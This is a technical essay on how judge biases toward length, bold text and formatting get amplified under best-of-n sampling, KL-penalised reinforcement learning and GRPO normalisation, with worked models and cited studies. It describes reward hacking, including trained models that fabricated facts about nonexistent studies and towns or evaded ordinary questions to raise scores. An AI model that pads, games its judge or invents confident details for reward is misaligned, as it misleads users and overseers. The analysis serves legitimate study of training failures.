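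A more important difference is that the agent's tasks compete for attention. For much of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so working harder on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on all the others. This is why rewarding a measured task can drive out an unmeasured one, and why a fixed wage can be the best contract. With a KL penalty and independent Q and F, the penalties for shifting each one add, so using more bold text doesn't make quality harder to improve.

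Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training and keep a version of its shared attention, a fixed budget that the agent divides among several dimensions of quality. They prove that the agent underinvests in dimensions the evaluation doesn't cover. The proof depends on this budget, so it doesn't show that a judge's bias toward bold text must reduce accuracy. They also assume that every dimension has some value to the developer, whereas a pure biased feature has none. When every dimension takes the same effort to improve, they can rank the agent's investments by how much the evaluation overweights each one. They note that differences in effort can overturn this ranking, so a judge's bias weights aren't enough to predict which bias will matter most.

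### What independence does

If Q and F are independent, long answers are on average as good as short ones. Selection or training can then favour length without lowering quality, so nothing in the score offsets the bonus for length. The original spread of lengths and the KL penalty limit how far length can go, but neither depends on whether the extra words are useful. If each added word instead directly lowered quality by more than b points, the total score would fall with length and the judge would discourage padding.

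Among real answers, quality and the feature are often correlated. Let ρ be their correlation among answers to the same prompt, and take b to be positive. The covariance of quality with the score is then σ_Q²(1 + rρ), and the variance of the score is σ_Q²(1 + 2rρ + r²). The derivation for best-of-n otherwise goes through unchanged and gives

rise in quality = m(n)σ_Q(1 + rρ) / √(1 + 2rρ + r²)

rise in bonus = m(n)σ_Q(r² + rρ) / √(1 + 2rρ + r²).

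The proportions are the same under a KL penalty because, when the quantities are jointly normal, the optimal trained model shifts each quantity's mean in proportion to that quantity's covariance with the score. Each table cell gives the quality gain under the biased judge as a fraction of the gain under an unbiased judge, followed by the bias share.

| r | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
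| 0.3 | 96%, −8% | 96%, 8% | 98%, 17% |
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 71%, 50% | 87%, 50% |
| 3 | −19%, 107% | 32%, 90% | 69%, 81% |

Quality falls only when 1 + rρ is negative, that is, when ρ is below −1/r. Since a correlation can't be lower than −1, this requires r above 1. At r = 3, for example, quality falls once ρ is below −1/3. In the normal model, a judge with r below 1 never makes the selected answers worse than average, however strongly the feature correlates with poor quality.

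The term rρ adds equally to the rise in quality and the rise in the bonus, so the bonus's rise overtakes quality's at r = 1 whatever the correlation. The correlation does affect how much of the quality gain remains.

The negative share in the first row means winners are shorter than average even though the judge rewards length. With ρ = −0.5, long answers tend to be poor, and the small length bonus doesn't make up for their lower quality. This happens whenever ρ is below −r, so a judge can have a length bias even when answers are getting shorter.

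If the judge is noisy, a positive correlation between length and quality can make a length bias useful, because length carries some information about quality that the noisy score lacks. With noise as large as the spread of quality and ρ = 0.5, a judge without a length bonus keeps 71% of the possible quality gain, and one with r = 0.3 keeps 74%.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the counterpart of correlation is whether effort on one task makes another easier or harder. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, which the employer can't measure, there is more reason to reward test scores. If the two compete for the teacher's effort, there is less reason to reward them, and the best pay rate for test scores can be negative. Under a KL penalty, a positive ρ corresponds to the first case and a negative ρ to the second.

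### Correlation among answers and the effect of a change

The correlation ρ describes answers that a model already writes, not the effect of changing the feature alone. A model may write more on subjects it handles well, so that its long answers are better than its short ones, but adding 200 words of repetition to a weak answer still wouldn't improve it. A model may instead ramble on subjects it handles poorly, so that its long answers are worse even though the length itself does no harm.

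For best-of-n, ρ, the correlation between length and quality, is the right quantity because the developer only chooses among answers the model has written. Training may begin by making those answers more or less frequent, but the model can also learn to pad answers on subjects it knows nothing about. The correlation from before training then overstates how much quality comes with the extra length.

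*Rent-Seeking Language Models* contains both kinds of measurement. The study trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built on each family, and used two larger reward models as the standard of quality. It called the part of the reward that this standard didn't support "rent". To measure how much rent came from formatting, it removed the formatting by fixed rules, kept the words, and scored the answers again. For length, it compared answers of different lengths that separate training runs gave to the same prompts. The paper acknowledges that this estimate is correlational.

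The standard's score rose slightly with length for answers from the Qwen models and fell with length for answers from the Llama models. The paper conjectures that the Qwen models elaborate in their longer answers, while the Llama models add padding. If so, the sign of ρ, like the two spreads, depends on which model writes the answers.

### Is format really cheaper than content?

Many researchers say that surface features are easier to vary than quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), says that surface features are exploited because they are easier to generate than better reasoning. Wang and Huang illustrate the difference with formatting, which is easy to produce, and factual accuracy, which is hard. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), who ran experiments on format bias, write in *From Lists to Emojis* that manipulating format is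 usually easier than improving quality.

Those experiments measured preferences and the spread of formatting, though, not how hard it is to improve content. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs that were otherwise identical. When Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n with a reward model they had deliberately biased towards bold text and lists, the fraction of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew. They also trained a model for three rounds on its own best and worst answers, as ranked by that reward model, and the fraction with bold text rose from 0.37% to 26.9%.

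The formula for yes-or-no features implies that the best-of-n change needed at least 0.017 nats, which is very little. The change through training needed at least 0.93 nats, enough to raise a normally distributed quality by about 1.4 standard deviations. Bold text was therefore easy to vary for the model that already used it often, but not obviously easier to vary than quality for the model that almost never did.

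Content may also have improved over those three rounds. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.06%. Some of that rise could be due to the bold text, since the correction covers only length. Scores on school mathematics rose from 76.9 to 80.5, while those on harder mathematics and on coding changed by less than a point. These tests cover only part of what the reward model scored, so they don't establish how hard it was to improve content.

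A proper comparison would need the within-prompt spreads of quality and of the bonus, both in the judge's points, or the KL divergence that each gain requires. It would also have to separate content from quality, because some content changes are easy to make and worthless. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, removing formatting accounted for 35% of the rent when a Qwen model trained against the Qwen reward model, but for at most 4% under the Llama reward model. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Models trained against the Llama reward model learned to avoid answering, and left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. These large changes in content required no improvement in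 the models' knowledge.

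## When does the bias take a growing share as more samples are drawn?

The bias share of best-of-n stays constant only if mean quality keeps rising linearly with the score, which it can't do on many tasks. An answer to a math problem is either right or wrong, so once a model has produced several right answers, none is better than the others. The judge's choice among them then depends on whatever else affects the score, even a length bonus of a hundredth of a point.

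### Right answers, wrong answers and a small length bonus

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. Quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge adds a length bonus, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 points and doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer outscores a correct one only if its bonus is more than one point larger. The difference between two bonuses has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so this happens in fewer than one pair in a trillion. In practice the judge picks a correct answer whenever there is one, and the longest correct answer when there are several.

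All n answers are wrong with probability 0.7ⁿ. The winner is therefore correct with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, compared with 0.3 for a single answer, so

rise in quality = 0.7 − 0.7ⁿ.

About 0.3n of the answers are correct, and the winner has the largest bonus among them. With m again for the expected maximum of standard normal draws,

rise in bonus ≈ 0.1 × m(0.3n).

The table averages over the possible numbers of correct answers instead of using 0.3n, which matters when n is small. The last column is the marginal bias share for one more sample.

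| n | Chance of a correct answer | Rise in quality | Rise in bonus | Bias share | Marginal bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.67 | 0.08 | 10% | 39% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 0.69 | 0.09 | 12% | 55% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 0.70 | 0.11 | 13% | 80% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 15% | 93% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 23% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.70 | 0.29 | 29% | nearly 100% |

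Quality has a spread of 0.46 points here, so r is about 0.22 and the normal formula predicts a bias share of 4.5% at every n. The true share is already about 13% at n = 2, because two answers are both right or both wrong 58% of the time, and the bonus then determines which one is selected. The share falls to 9% at n = 5 or 6, as correct answers replace wrong ones, and then rises.

In this example, the bias's growing share doesn't reduce correctness. At n = 1,000, the winner is longer than it would be with an unbiased judge, but just as likely to be correct. After the first couple of dozen samples, drawing more does almost nothing except make the winner longer.

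### Why the next sample stops adding quality

Gui and colleagues give a formula for the value of one more sample that makes the reason plain. With q(u) again for mean quality at score quantile u, going from n samples to n + 1 raises the winner's mean quality by

∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dq(u), from u = 0 to 1.

The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n answers all fall below quantile u and the new one lands above it. A new sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and the gain is the difference in quality between the two. For large n this factor is concentrated near the quantile 1 − 1/n, so the gain depends only on the slope of the quality curve close to the top.

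In the worked example, the lowest 70% of scores belong to wrong answers and the highest 30% to correct ones, so the quality curve jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0.7 and is flat above it. The formula gives a gain of 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ for the next sample, which shrinks by 30% with each draw. The matching curve for the bonus has no flat part at the top, and its gains shrink much more slowly and are roughly proportional to 1/n.

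### Two crossovers very far apart

The marginal bias share passes one half at about n = 12, when the chance of having at least one correct answer is already 98.6%. Reducing the spread of the bonus from 0.1 points to 0.01 moves this crossover to about n = 20, and reducing it to 0.001 moves it to about n = 27. Each tenfold cut in the bias delays the crossover by only seven or eight samples, because the gain in quality from each added sample falls exponentially.

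The difficulty of the problem matters far more. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, with the spread of the bonus back at 0.1 points, the marginal crossover comes at about n = 440. In both cases it comes when the chance of having no correct answer is a little over 1%. A developer who draws 64 answers to every prompt has therefore passed the crossover on any problem that the model solves more than about 7% of the time. On harder problems, most of the gain from the next sample is still in correctness, a difference that an average over prompts hides.

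With a bonus spread of 0.1 points, the full crossover, where the bonus accounts for half of the whole gain, takes more than a trillion samples. Quality can contribute at most 0.7 points, so the bonus must also contribute 0.7 points, or seven times its spread. The longest correct answer exceeds the average by that much only if there are several hundred billion correct answers. With a bonus spread of 0.01 points, the required number of samples has more than a thousand digits.

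The number of samples needed to reach the full crossover falls steeply as the bias grows. It is a little over 8,000 at a spread of 0.2 points and about 200 at 0.3 points. Tripling the spread from 0.1 to 0.3 points cuts this number by a factor of billions, but only moves the marginal crossover from about 12 samples to about 8. The marginal crossover depends mostly on the model's success rate, while the full crossover depends mostly on the size of the bias.

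### What if wrong answers can outscore right ones?

The example keeps right and wrong answers ten bonus spreads apart. With a smaller gap, a wrong answer with a large bonus can win. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest among the wrong ones. If both sets of scores are normal with the same spread and the correct answers have the higher mean, the probability that a correct answer wins tends to 1 as n grows.

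Quality may approach its ceiling slowly. Let Δ be the gap between the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ their common spread. Up to smaller corrections, the chance that a wrong answer wins falls as exp(−(Δ/σ)√(2 ln n)), which is slower than any fixed power of n. Gui and colleagues obtain the same rate for yes-or-no quality with normal errors. The ceiling still limits quality eventually, but with a strong bias it takes more samples before the winner is almost certainly correct, so quality accounts for part of the marginal gain for longer.

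Equal spreads are an assumption, and length may well vary more among wrong answers, some of which ramble. Yano and colleagues show that if the wrong answers' scores have the larger spread, the wrong side eventually wins even from a lower mean. They estimate that the two highest scores draw level at about

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and spread of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w are those of the wrong answers. If the bonus has a spread of 0.1 points among correct answers and 0.2 among wrong ones, and being correct is worth a full point, n* is about 5 × 10²¹ and nobody need worry. If the judge gives correct answers only 0.3 points more on average, n* is about 90. The estimate is a rough scale, since it leaves out the fraction of answers that are correct, and the authors don't offer it as the exact best number of samples.

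The bias share can grow even without exact ties. Essay grades, for example, might vary continuously up to some maximum, so that no two essays are equally good. Gui and colleagues show that when quality is bounded like this and errors are normal, the gap between the winner's quality and the maximum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln n). Quality can rise only by what remains of that gap, but the bonus can grow without limit, so the marginal bias share still approaches 100%, though more gradually than when answers are either right or wrong.

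### A bonus that an answer can collect only once

The share can also move the other way. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a spread of 1 point and no ceiling, and the biased feature is something an answer either has or lacks, such as a table of sources. Suppose also that 5% of the model's answers have one, independently of their quality, and that the judge adds 2 points for it. The bonus is twice the spread in quality, but because the feature is rare, r is only 0.44 and the normal formula predicts a bias share of 16%.

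For an answer with score s, measured from the mean quality, the odds that it has the feature are e^(2s − 2)/19. These odds are about even at s = 2.5 and about 20 to 1 at s = 4. The feature's prevalence among winners is the corresponding probability, averaged over the distribution of the winner's score.

| n | Prevalence | Rise in quality | Rise in bonus | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 1.28 | 0.48 | 27% |
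| 100 | 76% | 1.70 | 1.42 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 2.33 | 1.82 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 3.05 | 1.89 | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 4.24 | 1.90 | 31% |

The bias share rises at first because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer that also has the feature. It peaks at about 47% near n = 200. After that, nearly every winner has the feature, and the mean bonus can't rise by more than 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points. Quality has no such limit, so its part of the gain keeps growing.

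Beyond about 200 samples, prevalence therefore keeps climbing while the bias share falls. The bias has stopped contributing to further gains by then, but someone reading the selected answers would see the feature more often and conclude that the bias was getting worse.

The bias still lowers the quality of the selected answer. Once nearly every winner has the feature, the judge is in effect choosing the best answer from the 5% of samples that have it, and the rest are wasted. With a million samples, the winner is about 4.2 standard deviations better than average, while an unbiased judge would have found one 4.9 standard deviations better.

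In the best-of-n experiment by Zhang and colleagues, lists, like bold text, became more common as n increased. Under the deliberately biased reward model, the prevalence of lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. It also rose under the reward model that wasn't deliberately biased. These figures don't give the bias share because they don't include how much the content of the selected answers improved.

If quality and the bonus both have a limit, the bias share levels off. Suppose the judge gives 0.1 points for a bold heading instead of the length bonus, and half of the answers from the model that solves 30% of problems have one. Once n is large enough that some answer is correct and has the heading, selection has added 0.7 points from quality and 0.05 from the heading over the average answer. The bias share then stays at about 7% however many more samples the developer draws.

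### Coarse scores

A judge can also create a ceiling by giving many different answers the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score about 67% of the time, although the reference labels tied in only 16% of pairs. At least two answers almost always shared the top score. Picking the highest-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

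The answers in that comparison came from several model configurations, whereas best-of-n normally draws from one. Landesberg also ran a pilot with a different judge, using four answers from a single model to each of 24 prompts, and 69% of pairs tied there too.

Ties of this sort don't by themselves favour the biased feature. The plainest case is a judge that only accepts or rejects, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses. Let p be the fraction of correct answers, α the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, and β the rate at which it rejects correct ones. The judge accepts a fraction

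a = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β)

of all answers, so at least one of n is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, and an accepted answer is correct with probability p(1 − β)/a. With p = 0.3 and both error rates at 10%, there is an accepted answer among ten samples 98% of the time, and it is correct 79% of the time. More samples can't improve on the 79%, because the choice among accepted answers is random.

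The paper concludes that extra samples fully compensate for wrongly rejected answers, but under its formula this holds only if the judge never accepts a wrong answer. If β rises to 50% in the example, accepted answers are correct only 68% of the time, regardless of n.

The bias share of an accept-or-reject judge doesn't change with the number of samples, n, whatever causes the wrong acceptances. There are only two possible scores, so the mean quality at each score always lies on a straight line. Drawing more samples makes selecting an accepted answer more likely, and every part of the gain grows in the same proportion.

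Rounding can remove a small bias. If the judge in the first worked example rounded its scores to 0 or 1, the length bonus would almost never change a score. All correct answers would tie, and a random choice among them would have average length. The bias can return if something other than chance breaks the tie. Suppose a judge gives its top mark to 5% of answers, whatever their length, and the developer picks the longest of these. If length has a spread of 150 words, the winner is about 160 words longer than average at n = 100 and about 340 words longer at n = 1,000, though its quality hardly improves between the two.

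A finer scale usually reduces ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares ways of turning a judge's probabilities for each possible score into a single number. Going from 9 score levels to 99 sharply reduced ties for most methods that output a whole number, but not for the method that picks the most probable score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gave a continuous score that ordered many of the tied pairs better than chance. The judge could therefore detect differences in quality within some of the tied pairs.

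### Verdicts between two answers

Another way to break ties is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. The judge reports only which answer it prefers, not by how much, so a bonus of a hundredth of a point can decide the result just as a bonus of a whole point can. Given two correct answers from the first worked example, a judge that has to choose picks the longer one, which brings back the bias that rounding had removed.

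Whether this happens in practice depends on how the tied answers differ. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 for verdicts on 7,000 pairs instead of separate scores, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and selection achieved 61.2% of the possible improvement, up from 21.1%. Among the pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels had not, the judge chose a side 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for small gaps in quality to 94.1% for large ones. In most of these pairs, then, the judge identified a real difference in quality that the separate scores had missed. The overall result is inflated because one answer was deliberately unhelpful in 500 of the 7,000 pairs.

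Verdicts did not keep this advantage when the judge chose among four answers by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini, verdicts achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement and separate scores achieved 26.2%. With GPT-5, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts.

When two answers are equally good, the evidence suggests that the biased feature decides which one the judge prefers. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models that judge spoken answers on pairs that people had rated as equal, and every model preferred the longer answer. Such pairs made up only about 20% of the data, so the preference barely affected the ranking of whole systems. But best-of-n on an easy problem produces mostly such pairs. For text, Zhang and colleagues reported an 89.5% win rate for bold text, counting each tie as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs, declared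 a tie in 19% and chose the plain version in 1%. With lists, it declared a tie in 53% of pairs, so allowing ties removes some of the bias but not all of it.

Comparing answers may also strengthen the bias itself. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that language models preferred verbosity and an authoritative tone more strongly when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately. In the additive model, this would mean a larger b, in addition to the effect of breaking ties.

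Using length to adjust the scores runs into the same problem. Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores with answer length as an additional input. On average, selection achieved 2.6 percentage points more of the possible improvement, but the judges agreed with the reference labels about which of two answers was better 3.7 percentage points less often. He concludes that length broke the ties, but not in favor of the better answers.

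### Conditions that change the share

The table covers best-of-n from a fixed model. Repeated training is different because it can change the distributions of quality and of the feature.

| Quality and bonus among the model's answers | Bias share as n grows |
|---|---|
| Mean quality rises in a straight line with the score, as when both are normal | Constant |
| Quality has a ceiling and the bonus doesn't | Grows once good answers are common, with a marginal share approaching 100% |
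| The bonus has a limit and quality doesn't | May grow while winners acquire the feature, then shrinks towards zero |
| Both have a limit | Settles at a fixed value |
| The judge only accepts or rejects, and chance breaks ties | Constant |
| Many answers share the top score, and the feature breaks ties | Grows once top scores are common |
| Scores are normal, and wrong answers' scores have a larger spread than correct ones' | Grows eventually, as wrong answers begin to win |
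| Quality is bounded, and the bonus has much heavier tails than a normal distribution | Grows eventually, and quality can fall |

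## Why can reinforcement learning carry a small bias further than best-of-n?

Best-of-n chooses among answers that a fixed model already writes, and each further gain takes many times more samples than the last. Reinforcement learning changes the model, so each round of answers starts from where the previous round ended. If quality and the biased feature are normally distributed and training reaches the best trade-off between score and KL penalty, the score gain still splits between quality and the feature exactly as it does in best-of-n. Real training runs can give the feature a larger share for four reasons: quality can reach its limit before the feature does, increases in a rare feature compound from round to round, a common training method magnifies small score differences, and one habit can raise the score on many prompts at once.

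### The best model under a KL penalty

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training with a KL penalty of strength β (the weight written as λ in the discussion of cheap features) maximises

mean of S under π − β KL(π‖π₀).

The best choice is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(S(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the objective. For any π, the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as an exponential tilt of the original model.

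Since S = Q + bF, the factor exp(S/β) is exp(Q/β) times exp(bF/β). If Q and F are independent, training therefore reweights each of them separately. In the normal model, this shifts both means without changing the spreads. As already worked out for features that are easy to vary, quality rises by σ_Q²/β and the bonus by r² times as much, the same split as in best-of-n. For the word-counting judge with r = 0.3, a penalty of β = 0.42 adds 2.40 points of quality, 0.22 points of bonus and 108 words, the same as best-of-100.

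Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n. Reducing β to 0.1 raises every gain about fourfold, to 10 points of quality, 0.9 points of bonus and 450 extra words. Best-of-n would need more than 10²⁴ samples to match that. The normal model isn't believable for gains this large, especially for quality. Answers can easily grow by 450 words, but few tasks leave room for 10 points of improvement on a scale of 1 to 10.

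For a yes-or-no feature that is independent of quality, the optimum multiplies the odds of having the feature by exp(b/β). If half of the answers have a bold heading worth 0.5 points, training to the optimum raises that share to 73% with a penalty of β = 0.5 and to 99.3% with β = 0.1. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, gives the rule for any two outputs: training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(score difference/β). Two answers with the same score therefore keep their original probability ratio at the optimum.

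Developers often weaken the penalty or drop it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained reasoning models with β = 0. Their argument is that the penalty keeps a model close to the answers on which its reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker of final answers has no such limit. The argument doesn't carry over to a biased judge. He and colleagues instead reset the reference model from time to time, replacing π₀ with the current model. If training reached the optimum between resets, k rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kS/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would then move the log-odds of a feature as far as one round at β = 0.1. (Their actual method penalises only the most doubtful tenth or so of the samples, so this calculation doesn't describe it exactly.)

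### Quality runs out of room

Suppose each training update multiplies every answer's probability by the exponential of a small constant times its score S, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Natural-gradient updates, which measure step size by how far the model's probabilities move, do this when the model can set each probability freely. Once the constants add up to T, each answer's original probability has been multiplied by exp(TS), apart from rescaling, so the model is the optimum for a penalty of strength β = 1/T. Training without a penalty therefore passes through all the optima, from strong penalties to weak ones.

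Over a short stretch of this training, mean quality rises at a rate equal to its covariance with the score. If Q and F are independent, that is the current variance of quality, and the mean bonus rises at b² times the current variance of the feature. At every moment, then,

marginal bias share = r²/(1 + r²),

with the current spreads in r. The marginal crossover comes when r reaches 1.

The difference from best-of-n can be large, as with the math problem that the model solves 30% of the time. The length bonus has a spread of 0.1 points. At first the variance of quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the variance of the bonus is 0.01, so the marginal bias share is 4.5%. As the success rate p rises, the variance of quality, p(1 − p), shrinks. It falls to 0.01 when p is about 99%, so r reaches 1, the marginal crossover, at T = 5.4. The bonus keeps growing by 0.01 points per unit of training, and at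 T = 70 it matches the 0.7 points gained from quality. This full crossover takes about 13 times as much training as the marginal one, whereas best-of-n needed more than a trillion samples to reach it.

The calculation assumes that the spread of lengths stays the same as the mean shifts. A normal distribution has unlimited tails, so reweighting it can move the mean any distance. If a real model's answers never exceeded 800 words, the exact optimum couldn't either, and the spread would shrink as answers approached that limit. But training a neural network does more than reweight its old answers. If the network learns from its longer answers to keep adding paragraphs, it may start to write 1,000-word answers, and training can then favour the longest of those.

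Renewal of this kind isn't guaranteed, because training can also make outputs more alike. In a study by He and colleagues, a measure of the variety among images generated for the same prompt fell from 21.84 to 18.15 after training without a KL penalty on one task, and to 15.6 on another. A feature that becomes uniform stops adding to the score.

A simple model in training steps assumes that renewal does take place. Quality starts 2 points below its ceiling and closes the gap at a rate of 0.1 per step, while the bonus adds a steady 0.04 points per step. After t steps,

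rise in quality = 2(1 − e^(−0.1t))

rise in bonus = 0.04t.

| Step | Rise in quality | Rise in bonus | Bias share | Marginal bias share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 20% | 25% |
| 16 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 29% | 50% |
| 30 | 1.90 | 1.20 | 39% | 80% |
| 50 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 67% | nearly 100% |

The marginal crossover comes near step 16, when quality has made 80% of its possible gain. The full crossover comes near step 50. A developer who watched only the mean score would see a fast rise followed by a slow, steady one, and nearly all of the slow rise would come from padding.

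With an initial gap G, a closing rate k and a bonus of c points per step, the marginal crossover comes after ln(kG/c)/k steps and the full crossover after about G/c. Because c is proportional to the square of the bias weight b, halving b cuts c to a quarter. This moves the marginal crossover from step 16 to step 30 and the full crossover from step 50 to step 200. Reducing the bias delays both crossovers, but they still happen unless the bonus levels off or training stops first.

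### Rare features stay unseen and then spread quickly

Best-of-n can't select a feature that no sampled answer has. If one answer in 10,000 has it, a sample of 100 contains it about 1% of the time. Training can build on each small increase. Under the updates described above, the log-odds of a feature worth b points rise by b per unit of training, so its prevalence after T units is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) e^(−bT)),

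where p is now the feature's prevalence before training. This is logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that also describes a population growing towards a limit. The feature reaches half of all answers when

T = ln((1 − p)/p) / b.

For a feature worth 0.5 points that starts in one answer in 10,000, this comes at T = 18.4.

| Units of training | Prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
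| 15 | 15% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 25 | 96% |

The feature appears in fewer than 1% of answers for about half the time it takes to reach 50%. Someone who read 100 answers at T = 5 would most likely not see it at all. Prevalence then goes from 10% to 90% in fewer than nine units of training, even though the bias weight hasn't changed. So a sudden jump in prevalence isn't evidence that the judge or the training method changed at that point.

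The average bonus from the feature grows at a rate of b² times the feature's current variance, so it grows fastest when half the answers have the feature. Here the peak rate is 0.0625 points per unit of training. If the spread of quality is still 1 point, quality rises sixteen times as fast as that peak. If quality is near its ceiling and its spread has fallen to 0.2 points, quality rises at a rate of only 0.04, and the feature supplies most of the marginal gain while its prevalence is between 20% and 80%. After that, the feature's contribution fades because nearly every answer already has it.

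The long but limited wait depends on the type of update. Plain gradient updates change a feature's log-odds more slowly when the feature is rare. If a single parameter sets the log-odds, they rise at a rate of bP(1 − P), where P is the current prevalence, instead of b. A feature that starts at one in 10,000 then takes about 750 times as long to reach half of the answers as one that starts at 10%. With natural-gradient updates, it takes only about four times as long. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) derive a related effect for plain gradient updates, in which the more probable of two equally rewarded answers becomes even more probable relative to the other. Practical optimizers follow neither rule exactly.

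With eight samples per prompt, a feature that appears in one answer in 10,000 turns up on about one prompt in 1,250, so random changes during training could remove it before the judge has rewarded it often enough to make it common. The formula describes how a feature spreads on average once the model does sample it, which fits the lack of exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' control runs.

### Dividing by the group's spread

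Many developers train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares their scores. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. (This advantage belongs to a single answer and differs from the selected advantage.) The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

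Suppose that eight answers are equally good and that two of them have a bold heading worth b points. The mean bonus is b/4 and the standard deviation is b√12/8, or 0.433b. The advantages are

with the heading: 0.75b / 0.433b = +1.73

without it: −0.25b / 0.433b = −0.58.

The bias weight cancels, so a bonus of 0.0005 points produces the same update as a bonus of half a point. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the general formula for right-or-wrong rewards, which also applies to any two score values. If k of G answers have the higher score, each gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k), so the update pushes each answer with the feature harder when fewer answers in the group have it. A single answer with the heading in a group of eight would get +2.65.

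Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group's scores changes how much weight the groups have relative to each other. It doesn't change the split between quality and bonus within a group, because it divides both by the same number. Suppose a judge scores 100 groups of eight answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0.01 points for a heading. In 90 groups, all answers are equally good and two have the heading. In the other 10, two answers are correct and none has the heading. Without the division, the advantages of the correct answers add up to 15 and those of the answers with headings to 1.35, so correctness has 11 times as much weight as the heading. With the division, the totals are about 35 and 312, so the heading has nine times as much weight as correctness.

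Groups with tied quality are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that with eight samples per problem, 44% of groups on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, would be all correct or all incorrect. Under an exact right-or-wrong checker, the rewards in these groups have no spread and provide no training signal, so DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them. If a judge adds a tiny bonus to some of the samples, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their spread makes those differences as large as the ones in groups where quality varies. A filter that removes only groups with exactly zero spread would keep these groups.

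Other papers describe the same rescaling. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 to one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. After rescaling, both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) explains that in groups of two, rescaling keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), on training that teaches models to bluff, notes that a group whose rewards differ only slightly gets a large update.

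Noise in the judge's scores limits the effect. If the judge's errors have a spread of 0.1 points, a heading worth 0.01 points gives an average edge in advantage of only about 0.1 instead of 2.3. The bias weight then matters again, but relative to the noise rather than to the spread of quality. But the edge is the same on every prompt, while the errors partly cancel across prompts. GRPO implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation, which keeps the size of the bonus from cancelling out once the bonus is about as small as the constant. In one common framework the constant is a millionth, which is too small to help.

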